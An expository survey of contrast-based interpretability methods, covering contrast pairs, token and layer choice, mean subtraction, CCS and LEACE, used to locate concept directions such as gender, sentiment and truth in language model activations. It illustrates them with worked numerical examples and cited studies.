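# Contrast-based methods for locating concept directions in language model activations

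## Activations, features and directions

Contrast-based methods are techniques for finding where a concept shows up in a language model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers that the model computes from a text to predict how it continues. Many concepts, such as the language of a text, its sentiment or the truth of a statement, seem to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. Researchers look for such a direction by comparing the activations for texts that differ in the concept but are alike in most other ways. They use the resulting directions to detect a concept in new text and to change a model's output. The most ambitious application is the search for a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

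### From text to activations

A model splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Every layer recomputes each token's list and mixes in information from other tokens, so the numbers for "bank" differ between a text about rivers and a text about loans. An activation is the list computed for one token at one layer. A ten-token text in a model with 32 layers yields 320 activations, and in current models each typically contains thousands of numbers.

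Many methods use only the activation of the last token. In the models discussed here, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. The model also predicts the next word from that position. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) swapped activations between runs on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and found that information about the weekday reached the final token at layers 15 to 17. The choice of layer therefore matters as much as the choice of token, since reading the last token at layer 5 would have missed this information.

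### The arithmetic of directions

A list of numbers is also a vector. The vector (3, 4) is an arrow that runs three steps to the right and four steps up, and by the Pythagorean theorem its length is 5. Averages and differences work number by number, so the average of (1, 2) and (5, 4) is (3, 3), and (5, 4) minus (1, 2) is (4, 2). The same arithmetic works in thousands of dimensions, although nobody can picture an arrow there.

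A direction is where a vector points, regardless of its length. Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), a unit vector, which has length 1. The projection of an activation onto this direction is its dot product with the unit vector, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The activation (2, 1) has projection 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the activation (−1, 2) has projection 1. If the direction stands for a feature, meaning a property of the text that the activations encode, the projection measures how strongly the feature is present. For properties that don't come in degrees, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests reading the size of the projection as roughly the amount of evidence for the property in the text.

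Cosine similarity compares two directions. It is the dot product divided by both lengths, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). For example, the cosine similarity of (3, 4) is 24/25, or 0.96, with (4, 3) and 0 with (−4, 3).

### Gender in word vectors

The idea that a concept can be a direction is older than today's language models. Systems such as word2vec gave each word a single vector, the same in every sentence, based on which words tend to occur near each other. Subtracting these vectors captured relations between words, so "man" minus "woman" was close to "king" minus "queen". The same arithmetic paired "computer programmer" with "homemaker". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) wanted to find the gender direction so they could remove such stereotypes. They used vectors of 300 numbers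 learned from Google News text and took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, including she/he, daughter/son and Mary/John.

The ten differences were not parallel. Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons: words have several meanings ("grandfather" can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, but "grandmother" is not used that way), different pairs carry different associations, and any finite body of text adds noise. They therefore combined the ten differences by computing their top principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. This direction explained most of the variance. When they did the same with ten random vectors, averaging over 1,000 draws, the explained share fell gradually from one component to the next.

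Ten differences are a small sample for a claim about a 300-dimensional space. The comparison with random vectors makes chance an unlikely explanation for the dominant component, but it does not show that ten other pairs would produce the same direction. The paper's well-known plot of words sorted by gender also includes only a subset, picked for legibility, and the selection method is unclear. Both "male" and "female" had projections on the female side of the gender direction, with "female" further out, so either word's position would have been misleading without comparing it to the other.

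### The linear representation hypothesis

The corresponding claim about language models is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write that each feature has its own direction and that an activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. For example, if "French" has the direction (1, 0) and "past tense" has (0, 1), a text with strengths 3 and 2 produces the activation (3, 2).

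"Linear" can mean several things here, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows how three of them are related. A model computes a final vector λ for the text so far and has a fixed vector γ(y) for every word y that could come next. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). Under the paper's definition, gender has a linear representation if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and the corresponding differences for all other pairs of words that differ only in gender are positive multiples of a single vector g.

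This definition lets us measure and adjust gender. If the next word must be "king" or "queen", the logarithm of the odds for "queen" is λ · γ(queen) − λ · γ(king), which is a positive multiple of λ · g. Adding a vector h to λ raises those log-odds if h · g is positive, and does not change another concept if h is perpendicular to that concept's vector.

Park and colleagues tested the definition on 27 concepts in Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction far better than the differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Interventions also worked. After "Long live the", adding more and more of the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

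The theory has two limitations as a foundation. It covers only the final layer, whereas most searches for directions look at the middle layers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure there, and that nobody has a good explanation for this. The definition also requires a concept to have a natural opposite, as male and female do. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends it to concepts without one, such as whether a text is about an animal.

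Cosine similarities between directions also need careful interpretation, because training does not single out one correct way to measure angles. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but doubling the second number of every word vector turns them into (1, 2) and (1, −2), whose cosine similarity is −0.6. If the second number of λ is also halved, every output probability stays the same. Park and colleagues propose a different way of measuring angles, under which concepts that can vary independently come out perpendicular, and they report that most of their concept pairs do. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this pattern appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. A near-zero cosine is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are unrelated.

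### More features than dimensions

A space of 4,000 dimensions can hold only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and language surely involves more features than that. Elhage and colleagues used very small networks to show how a model can get around this limit. They trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions in a pentagon.

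Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and it causes interference between features. If features point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart, which is a cosine similarity of 0.31. A text that contains one feature at strength 1 will therefore seem to contain each neighbouring feature at strength 0.31. Interference is milder in large spaces, where the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It is also milder when features are rare, because they seldom occur together. The researchers stressed that it was very unclear how far their results for toy networks carry over to real language models.

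Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to store m features, if at most k of them are active at once and a dot product must recover each one. If any two feature directions overlap by less than ε/k, then k active features can distort a reading by no more than about ε. They also prove that not many fewer dimensions would be enough. A model can therefore store an enormous number of features, provided that only a small number are active at once.

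Garg and colleagues also distinguish the direction a feature adds to an activation from the best direction for reading the feature's strength, which may differ. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1 has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Projecting this onto the "cat" direction gives 2.6, which is too high because "happy" also adds 0.6 in that direction. A dot product with (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the "happy" direction, gives the correct strength of 2. Two methods can therefore return different vectors for the same feature without either being wrong.

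### Features that are not single directions

The hypothesis has a strong form, that all features are directions, and a weak form, that some are. There is evidence against the strong form. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year each in calendar order around a circle. A single direction cannot capture a position on a circle. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing only the position on the circle at early layers shifted the answers to questions like "Two days from Monday is" almost as much as replacing the entire activation, so these models use the circle to answer. GPT-2 also had the weekday circle but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so finding a circle does not by itself show that a model can use it.

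Researchers disagree about what the points between the days on the circle represent. Engels and colleagues saw "very late on Monday" shift towards Tuesday and took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift but found that clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal push along a separate early-to-late direction, off the circle, changed it by one to two hours. On this evidence, the weekdays are seven separate states, and time of day has a fairly ordinary direction of its own. Gupta and colleagues caution that the result may not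 extend to something like colour, because weekdays are discrete to begin with.

Besides circles, Lee and colleagues list two other exceptions: spirals for numbers in addition problems, and concentric layers for token position in an older type of network. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong hypothesis "almost certainly false" for this kind of model, while accepting that directions approximate some features well. The weak form has not been ruled out, but Lee and colleagues object that it is close to unfalsifiable, since one can always exclude a failed case from the "some" features it covers. They want every claim to specify its model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best example is a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. A linear classifier could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy but "mine" from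 "yours" with 99%, so the network did represent the board linearly, though not in the terms the researchers had first tried.

That seems the right standard for truth as well. Whether a truth direction exists depends on the model and the set of statements, and the circles neither prove nor rule out that one exists.

### An unknown direction in a mixed activation

Even when a feature has a direction, nothing in the model labels that direction, and a single activation isn't enough to identify it. Any activation can be written as a sum of vectors in infinitely many ways. For example, (3, 2) could be 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1), or 1 × (3, 2). In a real model, the topic, the language, the grammar, the last word and much else contribute to the sum, and the feature of interest may be a small part of it.

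Activations for weekdays show how large the effect of the surrounding text can be. Gupta and colleagues collected tens of thousands of web excerpts that end in the name of a day. Activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the radius of the circle formed by the days, not far below the distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. They then made seven versions of each excerpt, changing only the day, and subtracted the average activation of the seven from each. The spread fell to 0.23 and the activations formed seven clean clusters. Most of the scatter had come from the surrounding text, which shifted the activations for all seven days together.

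The day of the week is an easy feature to isolate because a single word expresses it, and that word can be swapped without changing the rest of the text. Truth depends on more than any one word, so to isolate it researchers have to write contrast pairs, which are texts meant to differ in only one way. The texts sometimes differ in other ways too.

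## Writing the contrasting texts

Contrast pairs are useful because subtracting one text's activation from the other's removes most of what the two texts share. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and "The Sun is a star." produces (5, 3) while "The Sun is a planet." produces (5, 1). "Paris is in France." produces (1, 4) and "Paris is in Spain." produces (1, 2). Within each pair, subtracting the false statement's activation from the true one's gives (0, 2), because the topic's contribution cancels. Subtracting the activation for "Paris is in Spain." from the one for "The Sun is a star." gives (4, 1), which mostly reflects the change of topic.

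The difference between the activations for the two texts in a pair contains the intended feature plus everything else that differs between the texts. This assumes that an activation is a sum of separate contributions. If the model processes the shared words differently depending on the word that changed, part of the shared words' contribution remains in the difference.

Matching also helps methods that only compare group averages, because it ensures that both groups cover the same topics in the same proportions. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the two groups' averages, so the calculation itself doesn't use the pairing.

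### Five ways to write a contrast

The simplest design pairs a question with each of its two possible answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) used pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two answers has to be right, so each pair contrasts a true text with a false one, even if researchers don't know which is which. The same design works for any task with two exclusive labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Because results can depend on wording, Burns and colleagues used between 8 and 13 prompt templates for each dataset.

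Other pairs consist of a true statement and a version with one fact changed, so the writer has to know the facts. The example about the Sun comes from *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), an independent researcher's study of small models.

Negation is a more mechanical way to reverse the truth of a statement. Inserting "not" makes "The city of Paris is in France." false. It also makes a false statement true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) gives the example "The city of Paris is not in Australia."

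Researchers can also give the model opposite instructions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs "Provide an accurate factual summary of this event." with "Make up plausible-sounding details about this event." This design suits styles and behaviours that no single word expresses, but the two texts in a pair match less closely. The paper's formality pair, for example, contrasts drafting a professional email about quarterly performance with texting a friend about how the quarter went. These requests differ in medium and reader as well as in formality. Also, an instruction to invent details is not a false statement, so a direction from such pairs may have more to do with fabricating than with falsehood.

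Some studies compare two groups of texts without pairing them. *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) gives the example of "What is the color of a tiger's fur? Orange." in one group and "What is the capital of France? London." in the other. With many texts, differences in topic should average out, but only if both groups have a similar mix of topics.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) shows how much an imbalance of topics can weaken steering. For ten concepts, the researchers built one dataset with a natural mix of topics and another of the same size in which about 90% of the texts came from one group of topics. With the skewed dataset, a standard method that subtracts the overall average produced directions with a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the topic direction, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When the researchers used their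 knowledge of the topics to remove the topic direction, the score rose to 0.583, which suggests that the topic caused the loss.

### What fails to cancel

Even carefully matched texts can differ in unintended ways. Wang and colleagues mention length, syntax, vocabulary, answer format and task framing. In the "Yes"/"No" design, one text always ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Burns and colleagues try to remove this surface feature by subtracting each group's average activation.

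Answer labels can also distort a comparison between cases that a model got right and cases that it got wrong. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If almost all the model's errors belong to one class, the two groups also differ in their correct label, and the resulting vector can capture a preference for one label instead of anything about reasoning. One possible remedy is to balance the labels within both groups.

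Negation adds differences of its own. Vicidomini gives three reasons for changing a predicate ("star" to "planet") instead of inserting "not":

- Models represent polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated, along a direction of its own. A pair made by negation would mix this direction with truth.
- The extra word changes the number of tokens and moves every later token by at least one position. The two texts then no longer match token by token, which weakens the cancellation.
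- Negated statements are worth studying separately. Vicidomini does this with four versions of each fact: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, and negated and false.

The first two reasons are good ones for a study meant to isolate truth from polarity. However, a direction found using only affirmative statements may not work on negated ones. Changing the predicate also leaves other differences between the statements. "Star" and "planet" have different associations, and "The Sun is a star" is probably the more common phrase in training text. Using a varied set of facts helps with word associations, which differ from pair to pair, but not with familiarity if true statements are usually more familiar.

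### Building contrasts automatically

Writing hundreds of pairs by hand takes time, but a language model can do some of the work. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 100 subjects for each concept, then inserted them into a template to produce pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad".

Templates work less well when the concept is itself a word, such as "bank", because it is unclear what the opposite text should be. AutoLexSteer, the system built by Wang and colleagues, bases its prompts on the word-guessing game Hangman. To find a vector that leads from "treasury" to "bank", it prompts the model to guess a word from the clues "money, finance, teller, account" and, in a second prompt, from "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The shared clues keep both prompts in the same area of meaning, while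 the remaining clues point to "bank" in the first prompt and "treasury" in the second.

The system finds related words in WordNet, a database of word meanings. OpenAI's GPT-4o then selects among them and writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words. The first of four filters uses fixed rules to remove lists that give away the answer, contain generic words such as "thing" or differ in length by more than two tokens. In the second, GPT-4o checks, among other things, that the shared clues fit both words. The third removes pairs if a probe cannot use the model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of list, and the fourth removes near-duplicates. About 130 of the 500 pairs remain.

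Wang and colleagues tested the vectors for 15 target words by adding them to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it completed sentences. GPT-4o rated the shift towards the target word from 0 to 2. The average was 0.66 for sentences that would otherwise have led to the related word, and 0.18 for unrelated sentences, where a low score is better. A simpler method, which subtracts the vectors that represent the two words before the model's first layer, averaged 0.21 and 0.24, so it was no more effective on the first kind of sentence than on unrelated ones.

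The researchers also built vectors for two behaviours, refusal and honesty. On harmful requests, their refusal vector scored 1.66, compared with 1.36 for one made from existing multiple-choice questions. On harmless requests, where the model should not refuse, the scores were 0.28 and 0.58. Results for honesty were similar. Better-controlled texts may explain the greater precision, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the clue-based vectors were averages over three related words the researchers chose by hand. GPT-4o also wrote and filtered the clues and rated the results, although its ratings agreed well with human annotators' ratings on a sample of 200. Wang and colleagues describe the results for behaviours as preliminary.

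Cui and Chen's method, Painless Activation Steering, needs no second model. It runs a model on multiple-choice questions with an answer key and builds the contrast from the model's correct and incorrect answers. One version uses matched pairs, in which both texts contain a question the model got wrong, once with the right answer ("What is the capital of France? Paris.") and once with the answer the model chose ("What is the capital of France? London."). The tiger example comes from an unpaired version, which compares questions the model answered correctly with questions it answered incorrectly. Another unpaired version uses whole questions with all their answer options. Its direction could reflect how hard the questions are, and it is vulnerable to the problem with labels described above.

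Cui and Chen tested three models on 15 tasks concerning social bias, moral judgement, truthfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). All three versions improved accuracy over the unsteered models. The matched version did best on bias, gaining 10.1 percentage points, but the version with whole questions did best on moral judgement, gaining 8.9 points. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, one model improved by a few points and the other two by little or nothing.

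These results show that automatic contrasts can be useful for steering. The main experiments compare the method with unsteered models, so they don't establish that automatic contrasts are as good as hand-written ones. The method also needs an answer key, so it can't be used where nobody knows the right answers.

### Which token to read

Two widely used methods, Contrastive Activation Addition and Representation Engineering, normally read activations at the last token, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). Cui and Chen also tried averaging over all tokens but dropped the idea after unpromising early results.

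The choice of last token matters a great deal. If a text ends in "planet" without a full stop, the activation at the last token reflects the word "planet" as well as anything the model has computed about the whole statement. If both texts in a pair end in a full stop, their last tokens are the same, so any difference between the two activations must come from information the model has moved there from earlier tokens.

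Vicidomini measured the effect with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. Before the first layer, when the model has not yet combined any words, the AUC should be exactly 0.5. It was 0.5 with the full stop but slightly higher without it, averaging 0.534 across six models. Leaving out the full stop also reduced the average advantage of a probe that used the whole activation over a single direction, from 0.094 to 0.016. A researcher who left it out might have concluded that one direction captures nearly everything about truth, when much of that direction reflected the final word.

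Reading the activations at the full stop works only if the model moves the relevant information there. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set the activations of every token to zero except full stops and question marks. GPT-2 still answered questions well when this was done in layers 7 to 11. A DeepSeek model did so only for the first and last layers, and a Gemma model only for layers 12, 15 and 17.

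*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the assumption that information about truth survives until the last token. In "Boston is in the US.", it would be more reasonable to read the activation at "US", where the claim becomes complete. This avoids relying on the full stop but brings back the problem that the words at that position differ between the texts. For a search meant to find truth rather than particular words, the full stop seems the safer default, provided that researchers check that the model uses it.

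Burns and colleagues found that the label that differs between two contrasting texts can be far from the token whose activations are read. They placed the label near the start of a prompt ("The following movie review expresses a [label] sentiment:") and the review after it, so both texts in a pair ended in the same words. A probe on the last token was 93.7% accurate, about the same as with their usual prompts. The model was DeBERTa, in which each token can draw on the text before and after it, so the result may not carry over to models in which tokens draw only on earlier text.

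### Which layer to read

The best layer varies between models and tasks. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default but sometimes got better results from middle layers. Cui and Chen found that steering worked best around layer 14 of 32.

High accuracy on one kind of text is not enough to choose a layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about cities in Llama 3.1 8B, and the probes were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10, the same probes rated almost all true negated statements as false and almost all false ones as true. In the middle layers, they handled both kinds well. The early probes had found something that goes with truth only in affirmative statements, which could not have shown up in a test without negated ones. For arithmetic, directions that separated correct from incorrect results appeared only in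 much later layers.

When researchers try all 29 layers, the best one will look good partly by chance, as Vicidomini notes, so they should choose the layer with one set of texts and evaluate the direction with another.

### Would other texts give the same direction?

A direction that depends on the particular texts used to find it is of limited use. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a problem this is for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. ("Fertility" is the average number of tokens per word.) For each language, they used 100 pairs of messages covering 25 topics. Each pair had one pleased and one annoyed message about the same topic. They ran the messages through three Gemma 4 models and AfroLlama.

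The researchers used ten topics to choose a layer and kept the other fifteen for the test. They randomly split these fifteen into groups of seven and eight, computed a direction from each group and measured the cosine similarity between the two directions. The agreement is the average similarity over 100 such splits, and it would be 1 if both groups always gave the same direction. The researchers kept all pairs about a topic in the same group, so shared topics could not inflate the agreement. They also trained a probe on the ten topics and tested whether it could distinguish pleased from annoyed messages about the other fifteen.

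| Language | Tokens per word | Agreement between directions | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.14 | 0.74–0.87 | 97–100% |
| Hausa | 1.78–2.03 | 0.59–0.76 | 77–87% |
| Yoruba | 2.57–2.95 | 0.10–0.40 | 63–74% |

*Ranges across the four models, for texts by native writers and activations of the last token.*

The Yoruba results show why accuracy alone can mislead. In the smallest Gemma model, a probe classified 62.5% of the Yoruba messages correctly, which is better than chance, so the activations contained some information about sentiment. But the agreement was only 0.10, meaning that two samples of about 30 pairs gave almost unrelated directions.

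Said and colleagues repeated the study with twenty different ways of splitting the 25 topics into ten and fifteen. English came first, Hausa second and Yoruba third in all 77 comparisons for which they had complete results. The values were much less stable, and for Yoruba in the smallest Gemma model they ranged from −0.12 to 0.28. The repeats show that the order does not depend on one particular choice of topics, but all twenty splits reuse the same texts, so they don't show whether the order would hold for new ones.

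Agreement falls as the number of tokens per word rises, but the study does not show that tokenisation is the cause. It covers only three languages, which also differ in grammar and in the amount of training data the models had for each. The three native writers in each language also covered different topics, so the study cannot separate the effects of writer and topic.

The directions also depended on the source of the texts. For Hausa and Yoruba, directions from native texts had a median cosine similarity of only 0.34 with directions from human translations of the English pairs, and 0.40 with those from machine translations. Some of this gap is noise, because many of the directions were already unstable. Still, researchers should not assume that translated English pairs will give the same direction as native texts.

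High agreement can also be misleading. Said and colleagues computed a separate direction for sentence length and rejected any layer where its absolute cosine similarity with the sentiment direction was 0.15 or more. Without this rule, they would have selected a layer with an agreement of 0.94 in one analysis of Yoruba that averaged over all tokens. The supposed sentiment direction in that layer had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the length direction.

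## Subtracting an average: what it removes and what it leaves

When two texts contain the same question, one answered "Yes" and the other "No", the difference between their activations reflects both the last word and which answer is true. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, expect the last word to account for most of the difference. A search for the clearest separation between the two kinds of text would then find the difference between "Yes" and "No" instead of the difference between true and false.

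Burns and colleagues address this with mean subtraction, which several papers call normalisation. They average the activations of all texts that end in "Yes" and subtract this average from each of them, then do the same for the texts that end in "No". If φ(x) is the activation for text x, and μ_yes and μ_no are the two averages, the centred activations are:

φ(x_yes) − μ_yes

φ(x_no) − μ_no

Researchers can do this step without knowing which answers are right, because they add the endings themselves. Recent work by Canavan and colleagues still starts this way, as does *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025).

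### Why the ending cancels and truth remains

Suppose the activation for question i is cᵢ + s_yes + tᵢd when the text ends in "Yes" and cᵢ + s_no − tᵢd when it ends in "No". Here cᵢ is what the question's content adds, s_yes and s_no are what the two endings add, and d is the truth direction, whose length reflects how strongly the model represents truth. The number tᵢ is +1 if "Yes" is the correct answer and −1 if "No" is. A true text therefore contains +d and a false one −d, whichever word it ends in.

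Let c̄ and t̄ be the averages of cᵢ and tᵢ over all questions. The averages of the two groups are:

μ_yes = c̄ + s_yes + t̄d

μ_no = c̄ + s_no − t̄d

Subtracting each group's average from the activations in that group gives (cᵢ − c̄) + (tᵢ − t̄)d for the "Yes" text and (cᵢ − c̄) − (tᵢ − t̄)d for the "No" text. Every text in a group has the same ending, so the average contains the ending's full contribution and the subtraction removes it. If "Yes" is correct for exactly half of the questions, half of the texts in each group are true and half are false. Their truth contributions then cancel in the average, so t̄ is zero and the subtraction leaves those contributions unchanged.

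In an example with four questions, each activation has three numbers, which represent the ending, truth and content, in that order. The ending "Yes" adds 3 to the first number, and "No" subtracts 3. The third number is 2, −1, 0 and −1 for the four questions, respectively.

| Correct answer | Text ending in "Yes" | Text ending in "No" | Difference | Centred "Yes" text | Centred "No" text | Centred difference |
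|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (3, 1, 2) | (−3, −1, 2) | (6, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 2) | (0, −1, 2) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Yes | (3, 1, −1) | (−3, −1, −1) | (6, 2, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) | (0, 2, 0) |
| No | (3, −1, 0) | (−3, 1, 0) | (6, −2, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −2, 0) |
| No | (3, −1, −1) | (−3, 1, −1) | (6, −2, 0) | (0, −1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −2, 0) |

The group averages are (3, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 0). Before we subtract each group's average from its activations, the ending makes up 36 of the 40 units of squared length in every difference. Afterwards, only truth remains in the differences, and its sign gives the correct answer. The centred activations still contain content, which cancels only in the differences.

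Without this step, the effect of the ending would depend on the search method. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the main method of Burns and colleagues, trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a feature from activations. CCS uses no labels and requires the probabilities of the two answers to a question to add up to one. A probe could meet this requirement without using truth at all, by giving every "Yes" text a probability near 1 and every "No" text a probability near 0. The top principal component of the differences is less vulnerable because the standard calculation subtracts the average difference, here (6, 0, 0), which removes the ending anyway.

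Subtracting the group averages removes the ending's contribution even if it isn't perpendicular to the truth contribution. If "Yes" added (3, 1, 0) and "No" added (−3, −1, 0), these would also be the group averages, and the centred activations would be the same as those in the table. Deleting each activation's component along (3, 1, 0) would also remove the ending's contribution, but it would remove a tenth of the squared length of the truth contribution too, because the two directions overlap.

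### Why one overall average is not enough

Subtracting the average activation over all the texts would not remove the effect of the ending. In the example, the average of all eight activations is (0, 0, 0), so subtracting it would change nothing. More generally, subtracting the same vector from both texts in a pair never changes the difference between them, so removing the effect of the ending requires separate averages for "Yes" and "No".

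The same reasoning applies to prompt templates, the fixed wordings into which researchers insert each question. "Yes" might add 3 in one template and 1 in another, and "No" might subtract the same amounts. If both templates have the same number of texts, the average contribution is 2 for "Yes" and −2 for "No". Subtracting these averages leaves the "Yes" texts with +1 in the first template and −1 in the second, and the "No" texts with the opposite values. The differences are then (2, ±2, 0) in the first template and (−2, ±2, 0) in the second. They vary as much along the ending coordinate as along the truth coordinate, so their top principal component no longer isolates truth.

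Burns and colleagues therefore compute the averages separately for each template. When they train a probe on one dataset and test it on another, they compute new averages for the second dataset. Using the probe to judge whether a single sentence is true therefore also requires averages from a collection of texts in the same format, though those texts don't need labels.

### Rescaling and sample size

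Some researchers also rescale the centred activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes dividing each group by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its activations spread around their average. Burns and colleagues instead divide by the group's average length times the square root of the number of dimensions. They consider rescaling less essential than subtracting the average and think many other choices would work. Angsten and Hays omit rescaling in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) because it does not affect how well CCS performs.

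Rescaling can put groups with different spreads on a common scale, but it doesn't remove an ending that subtraction has left behind. It can also keep content from cancelling exactly within a pair. If the "Yes" group is divided by 1 and the "No" group by 1.25, a content contribution of 2 stays 2 in the "Yes" text but becomes 1.6 in the "No" text.

The averages also need enough questions. With a single question, each group's average is its only activation, so subtraction leaves only zeros. Burns and colleagues report that CCS sometimes works well after training on a single pair, but the averages in that experiment must have come from more than that one pair. Their result therefore doesn't show how many pairs the averages need.

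Chance still affects t̄ when there are more questions. Suppose "Yes" is correct for half of all the questions a researcher could ask. In a random sample of n questions, t̄ will typically be about 1/√n away from zero, which is 0.2 for 25 questions and 0.04 for 600.

### When linear classifiers cannot detect the ending

The example assumes that activations are neat sums, but one guarantee holds without that assumption. It comes from research on concept erasure, which tries to remove information about a concept, such as a person's gender, from activations. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove that when all classes have the same average activation, and only then, no linear classifier can do better than giving every text the same prediction. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight, then adds the results and a constant.

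The theorem measures performance with a convex loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions where the penalty for the average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

One half of the proof follows almost directly from this property. Suppose we replace any linear classifier's prediction for each text with its average prediction over all texts in the same class. This can't increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Since the classifier is linear, its average prediction for a class equals its prediction for the class's average activation. If all classes have the same average activation, every text gets the same replacement prediction, so the original classifier does no better than some constant guess.

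Conversely, if two classes have different averages, some linear classifier has a lower cross-entropy loss than the best constant guess. Adding a small positive weight on the direction from one class's average to the other's lowers the loss, at a rate that depends on the distance between the averages. Belrose and colleagues prove this for any number of classes. They also show that the class averages are equal exactly when every number in the activation has zero covariance with the class labels.

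For contrast pairs, the classes are the two endings. Subtracting each class's mean gives both classes an average of zero, so no linear classifier can use the centred activations to predict the ending with a lower loss than a constant guess. This holds however many dimensions the activations have and however many of them the endings affect.

LEACE itself is for cases where the class of a new text is unknown. It applies one formula to every activation, making the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model, for short biographies. Classifiers then predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The simpler method works for contrast pairs because the ending of every text is known.

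### What equal averages leave open

A classifier can be accurate without having a low loss. Suppose four centred "Yes" texts have projections of 1, 1, 1 and −3 on some direction, and four "No" texts have −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages are zero, but a cutoff at zero classifies six of the eight texts correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AUC, which can differ from 0.5 even when the averages are equal. A probe trained with cross-entropy to predict the ending would not find this cutoff, because the two large errors cancel out the benefit of the six correct answers. But CCS uses a different loss that is not convex, so the theorem doesn't strictly rule out that CCS finds some remaining information about the ending.

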